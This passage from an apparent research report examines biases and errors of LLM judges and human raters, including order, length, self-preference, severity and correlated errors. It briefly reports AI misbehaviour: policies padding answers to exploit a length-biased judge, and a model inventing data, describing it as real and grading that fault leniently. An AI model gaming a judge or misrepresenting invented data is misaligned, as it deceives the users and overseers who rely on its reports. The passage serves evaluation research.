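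Other results are more favorable to AI assistance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's suggestions raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points on difficult items that the model had answered correctly. On items it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points, so the suggestions were not clearly harmful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked the requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. On most requirements, people using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone.

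Help from a good enough assistant can therefore be worthwhile for producing accurate labels. But labels for testing a model judge need to be independent of that judge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 people on subjective labelling tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but did not work faster. Evaluating the model against their labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 for some categories, compared with labels from people who had worked alone.

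When raters get help from the AI judge, an increase in agreement between them and the judge could mean that the judge has improved or that the raters have started to copy it. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by having people label a random sample without help and testing the judge only on that sample. Mixing outputs with planted errors into the raters' normal work would also show how many errors they miss with and without help.

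## How the errors of human raters and model judges differ

A human rater and a model judge can each be wrong on 20% of pairs and still produce labels of very different value. If the person's mistakes are scattered, other raters will outvote most of them. If the model is wrong because it is biased toward long answers, a second run will repeat the mistake, and a second model may as well. Researchers can detect such biases without knowing which answer is better. They change something that should not matter, such as the order of the two answers, and check whether the verdict changes.

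### The order of the answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. The two answers were so similar that a judge had little reason to prefer either. Three judges then saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
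| Claude v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude v1 favored the first answer on only 11% of pairs and the second on 29%, so it had apparently been favoring the label "Assistant A" in part. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency to 77.5%, but made each verdict four times as expensive.

Newer model judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues showed judges every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps, though GPT-5.4's was above 5 points. This measure captures only a net lean, so a judge whose inconsistent verdicts favor the first and second answers equally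 scores zero. *LLMAdBench* (2026) instead counted every inconsistent verdict when eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertising. On average, 31% of verdicts were inconsistent, and the best judge's rate was 24%.

Model judges can also favour the second option. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries depended on the order in which the summaries appeared. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the first in both orders for one. GPT-4o mini also favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Unless the better answers happened to come first on those questions, the same model favours different positions on different tasks.

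One can separate this lean from quality by adding a term β to the Bradley–Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) describes:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(first) − r(second) + β))

*BayesJudge* estimates position bias, β, at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At these values, Haiku would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time, and DeepSeek 53%. Judging each pair in both orders lets this bias cancel out. Randomizing the order requires only one judgment per pair and treats competing systems fairly over many pairs, but the label on any one close pair may still depend mostly on the order.

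Whether a judge's inconsistency matters depends on what its verdicts are used for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts come largely from pairs of answers that are close in quality, which often matter least when ranking systems. In Wu's experiments with reward models, however, wrong labels on close pairs did the most damage. A judge whose verdicts change with the order of the answers could therefore be a poor source of training labels, even if the effect is harmless in a benchmark.

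The order in which responses appear also affects people, as Zheng and colleagues note. Studies usually shuffle the order for human raters but do not show the same person both orders, because that person might remember the pair. Shuffling keeps the effect from favoring one system but does not measure its size.

### Length and vocabulary

Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges prefer longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9% (two answers). All three correctly called identical answers a tie.

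A correlation between length and verdicts is weaker evidence, because a longer answer may be better. Better judges can pass this crude test and still have a subtler preference. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark work that university examiners had already marked. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used more varied words or had more complex sentences. These effects were small in the models' marks, where vocabulary was the strongest predictor, and close to zero in the examiners' marks.

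People do favor length in other settings. In Google's comparison of human and AI labels, human raters judged the trained policies' summaries, and extra length explained more than half of the policies' apparent gain. Examiners with a marking scheme may have less reason to be impressed by length than people choosing between two short texts. Developers can estimate win rates at equal length, as the Google team did, or add padded copies to the test set to see which raters prefer them.

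### Favoring their own work

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with people's and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-4 and Claude v1 also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The team concluded that it could not tell whether self-preference existed.

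In Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, seven models each wrote data analysis projects, and all seven graded every project with the same rubric. On average, a model scored its own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other six models did.

| Model | Own grade minus the other models' average |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
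| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

Alexander points out that models that are generous to themselves tend to be generous to everyone. This explains much of the difference between the rows but not the 9-point average. If every grader only added or subtracted a fixed number of points, these amounts would cancel in the average over the seven models, since each is both an author and a grader.

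Most of the average comes from Haiku; the other six models average only 4 points. Haiku often invented its data and described them as real, which the rubric says should get a zero. When Alexander planted this fault in a good project, the other six models all gave it 0%, while Haiku gave it 100%. Haiku may therefore grade its own projects highly because it overlooks this fault in anyone's work. The other models rated Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol as the best writers, and these two were also the strictest graders and marked themselves down.

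A model's preference for its own work is easier to test on tasks with a known answer, because the preference is clearly an error when the work is wrong. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 graded its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs, and GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. A model that missed a mistake while writing may also miss it while grading.

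Developers rarely ask people to grade their own work, and they can apply the same rule to models. For this reason, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, used a GPT model to judge recommendations written by Claude. This removes the direct conflict of interest, but a model from another company can still share the weaknesses of the model it grades.

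### Strict and lenient judges

A judge's severity is the average distance between its grades and a human's grades for the same work. Alexander also had the seven models use rubric items worth 100 marks in total to mark 56 student projects that teaching assistants had graded.

| Judge | Average difference from assistants | Correlation with assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6 | 0.46 |
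| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −27 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −41 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48 | 0.61 |

(Haiku marked only 50 of the projects.)

The judge whose marks were closest to the assistants' was the worst at ranking the projects, although one of the furthest away was the best. Opus's marks differed from the assistants' by an average of 41.4, ignoring direction, and were 41.2 lower on average, so it must have marked nearly every project too low by the assistants' standard. Adding a constant to its marks would correct much of that error. It would not help Haiku, whose errors went in both directions. The comparison does not show whose standard was right, since the assistants may have marked beginners generously.

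Models can be just as lenient on other tasks. Most model judges of university proofs were too generous. In Chowdhury and colleagues' study, three experts decided whether suggestions for improving websites were useful. GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the suggestions the experts had rejected, although it had been far too strict with agent runs in iOSWorld. A judge's severity therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

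One sentence asking GPT-5.4 to be more conservative raised its kappa with the experts' majority from 0.40 to 0.48. Repeating the grading changes the results much less. In Alexander's data, three grades by one model for the same first draft spanned 6 percentage points on average, while the models that graded highest and lowest differed by an average of 28 points on a writer's first drafts.

People also differ in severity, as the German law examiners did, but a panel usually includes both strict and lenient members, so part of the difference averages out. A single model judge applies its own standard to every item, with no other judges to offset it.

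### Marks that bunch in the middle

The essays marked by OpRaise also revealed a bias that an average difference doesn't show. The study used 761 essays by 125 students at three universities, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks ‘homogenised’ university marking, Cambridge study warns*. Every model gave several marks less to essays that examiners had given 75, and several more to essays they had given 50. Models and examiners agreed on average for essays with marks somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s. Averaging the three models' marks did not help, because all three had the same bias.

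Some of this pattern would appear with a second human examiner. If the average mark is 60 and two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6, essays that one examiner marked at 75 will average about 69 from the other, because some of the first mark was luck.

The spread of the marks is a better test, but it also needs an allowance for noise in the examiners' marks. OpRaise divided the spread of each model's marks by the spread of the examiners' and found ratios from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 means equally wide. If 60% of the variance in examiners' marks reflects the quality of the essays and the rest is noise, a perfect judge would have a ratio of √0.6, or about 0.77. The highest ratios in the study may not indicate any fault, but 0.47 almost certainly does.

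Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* describes the same pattern for two versions of ChatGPT that marked 50 bioscience essays. Both gave weak essays higher marks, and strong essays lower marks, than human markers did. Their average marks were also usually higher than the human average, by up to 16 marks, so the same judge can both narrow the range of marks and be too generous overall.

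Rescaling a model's marks to match the spread of human marks is easy, but it also enlarges the errors. It would work well if the model ranked the essays correctly, but in the OpRaise study the rank correlation with examiners was only 0.36 to 0.65. Trying a range of prompts in that study did not remove the bias either. According to Times Higher Education, the ChatGPT study suggested describing each mark range in distinct terms instead of words like "good" and "excellent".

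Another option is to have the judge compare essays instead of marking them, so that it can't default to a middle mark. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports very high agreement with human judges after a switch from marks to comparisons. The company sells this kind of assessment, so its result needs independent confirmation.

### Ties and grading scales

Model judges seem to call ties less often than human raters do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked crowdworkers and models which of two booking assistants a user would find more satisfying. Crowdworkers answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 called a tie on 0.6% of the pairs and GPT-5 mini on 7.4%.

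This difference alone limits agreement between Gemma and a crowdworker to about 79%. Their actual agreement was 60% with ties and 77% without them, so ties account for nearly the whole gap. It isn't obvious who was right. Some pairs were probably equally good, but "about the same" is also an easy answer for someone who hasn't read two long dialogues carefully. A forced choice does more harm in training than a tie because it teaches the reward model a difference that people may not see. Using the judge's probabilities as soft labels reduces this problem.

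The numerical scale also affects grades. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models grade 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so all three scales allowed equally fine distinctions. The intraclass correlation between the students' and models' average grades was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

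These differences are small for 150 items, and the 0–10 scale, not 0–5, gave the highest agreement on the MT-Bench items. Some models also graded inconsistently across scales. On the full MT-Bench set, the intraclass correlation among a model's grades on the three scales was 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.48 for a small Mistral model. The scale affected people too. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. A developer should validate a judge on the scale it will use, because doubling a grade out of 5 may not give the grade out of 10.

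### Errors of human raters

Much human error is inconsistency. In the study of booking assistants, two crowdworkers who both picked a winner agreed 65% of the time, while a crowdworker and a model judge agreed 76% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, each crowdworker would have found the better dialogue 78% of the time and the judges about 98%. The judges' figure is probably too high, because people and models may both favor features that don't make a dialogue better. But the data fit a judge that is much more consistent than one crowdworker. In only 7 or 8 of the 175 pairs did both crowdworkers agree with each other and disagree with a judge.

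Fatigue can concentrate human raters' errors on the items they see last. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time at the start of a session and 70% at the end. If three raters see the items in the same order, their majority will be right on 94% of the early items and 78% of the late ones. A system whose outputs come last gets the least accurate labels. Li and colleagues shuffled the items for their students, who each gave 450 grades, partly to spread this effect across items. Repeating a few early items at the end of a session would measure the decline. A model judge that gets each item in a separate request has no such decline.

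Errors caused by time pressure are harder to average out, because hurried people tend to take the same shortcuts. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters had three minutes for a long passage and had to go by how convincing the argument sounded. Adding more raters under the same limit probably wouldn't help, since the same arguments would convince them too. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers could show some raters a wrong claim in confident wording and others the same claim with hedges. More time, access to the source and planted errors that keep raters alert should all make ratings more accurate.

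Raters with similar qualifications can also understand a task differently. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded legal documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant to a search query. Across 812 pairs of query and document, the auditors who graded a pair all agreed 54% of the time, but on 18% of pairs at least one chose "relevant" and another "irrelevant". One query was for "rules of procedure", which both the court and its training institute have. Whether the institute's rules are relevant depends on what the user wanted, which auditors can't determine from legal knowledge.

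Relying on one of these auditors could be riskier than relying on a model. Fernandes and colleagues used each auditor's labels to rank 15 search systems by a standard score that rewards putting the most relevant documents first. They then compared each ranking with the one based on the average of all four auditors' labels. Kendall's τ was 0.92 and 0.94 for two auditors but only 0.54 for the other two. For three models, each with two prompts, it was between 0.81 and 0.92, even though the comparison favored the auditors, whose labels were part of the average. The two auditors with low values had left 99 and 87 pairs ungraded. Answering "cannot judge" is better than guessing, but when a ranking is based on one auditor, no one else's labels fill the gaps.

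Discussion helps raters find oversights and settle on a common standard. Chowdhury and colleagues' three experts labeled 43 suggestions, and their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.72 after a debate in which they changed nine of their 129 labels. Many of the disagreements had been about how useful a suggestion had to be. However, labels are no longer independent after a debate, and a persuasive rater can win an argument while being wrong. How the judge compares with the experts also depends on which figure is used. Its kappa of 0.48 with the majority is higher than the experts' initial 0.38 but about two-thirds of their final 0.72.

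Undisclosed use of AI removes the main advantage of having several human raters. Three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority on 90% of pairs. If two of them secretly copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority always matches the model's verdict, so it is right only 80% of the time. One annotator in the pilot for the research-plan study was caught using a language model, but a project that doesn't check for this won't know how common it is.

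Experts who see a model's grade first tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier Brazilian dataset in which an expert checked a model's relevance grades and fully agreed with them. In another, people graded a sample themselves and reached a kappa of only 0.31 with the model, though the tasks differed.

### When models agree with each other

Model judges often agree with each other more than they agree with people. The table gives kappas, and the judges' agreement in the last row is calculated from published rates.

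| Task | Two models | Models and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of legal documents | 0.63–0.91 | 0.32–0.53 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Psychology essays | above 0.74 | 0.33–0.61 | – |
| Booking assistants | about 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

(The essay study compared examiners with the three models' combined marks. The first two rows use quadratic weights.)

The models may all recognize quality well while people add noise, or the models may share errors that people don't make. Comparing the last two columns helps distinguish these explanations. If models recognized the same quality as people with less noise, they should agree with a person at least as often as another person does. They do for the booking assistants but not for the legal documents, where the models must have shared something that the auditors did not.

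All six combinations of model and prompt were more lenient than the auditors, grading fewer documents as irrelevant than any auditor did. The combinations with the smallest bias agreed best with people. The kappa range of 0.63 to 0.91 overstates agreement between different models because it includes three pairs that used the same model with two prompts, with kappas of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.91.

Models do not always agree so well. In the grading-scale study, Li and colleagues found that the 12 students' average grades for open-ended answers were more reliable than the six models' averages. Averaging over more raters improves reliability, which favors the students, but they remain ahead when the published figures are converted to single raters. The intraclass correlation is 0.43 for a student and 0.22 for a model on MT-Bench, and 0.53 and 0.18 on summaries. These figures count differences in how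 harshly raters grade as disagreement, which may explain much of the gap. A single model was slightly more reliable than a single student at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### What averaging and training do to errors

Five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority on 94% of pairs. If five model judges are also each right 80% of the time, but all five are wrong on the same 15% of pairs and make independent errors on the rest, their majority is right on only 85% of pairs. Adding more such judges would not raise accuracy above 85%.

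Statisticians describe this with an effective number of votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as this many independent judges would:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of nine judges amounted to two effective votes. This calculation covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every judge scores ten marks too high, their average will also be ten marks too high.

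Alexander's planted errors show that a panel of models may help little. When he gave one project a false main finding, the seven models' average grade fell from 95% to 92%, a smaller change than the typical difference between repeated grades by the same model. Human panels have the same problem when all their members miss the same bug, so the raters' independence matters more than whether they are human.

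Random errors mainly weaken the training signal. Suppose raters prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, A still wins 73% of comparisons, and the learned difference falls to about 1. The better answer still gets the higher reward, so the policy learns to favor it.

A systematic error changes the direction in which training pushes the policy. Suppose a judge treats every extra 100 words as worth half a point of reward. If two equally good answers in the training data differ by 40 words, it picks the longer one 55% of the time, which a developer would hardly notice in an agreement figure. But the policy can add 400 words of padding and gain 2 points, so its reward rises even if the padding lowers the real quality by 1 point. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this drift but does not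 correct the judge's bias.

More labels from the same judge make the problem worse, because the reward model learns the preference for length more precisely. The policy's answers then contain more of what the judge scores highly, and if the same judge also evaluates them, their scores rise, much as they did for the research plans.

Leniency can also stop improvement, because a grader's comments don't help a writer fix faults that the grader overlooks. In Alexander's experiment, the models revised their projects after reading a grader's comments. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 100% to 6 of the 21 first drafts it graded, which left the models that wrote them little to act on. Scores rose by 13 percentage points under Gemini and by 22 under the stricter GPT-6 Luna. The two graders used different standards and saw different drafts, so this gap is only suggestive evidence that leniency limits improvement.
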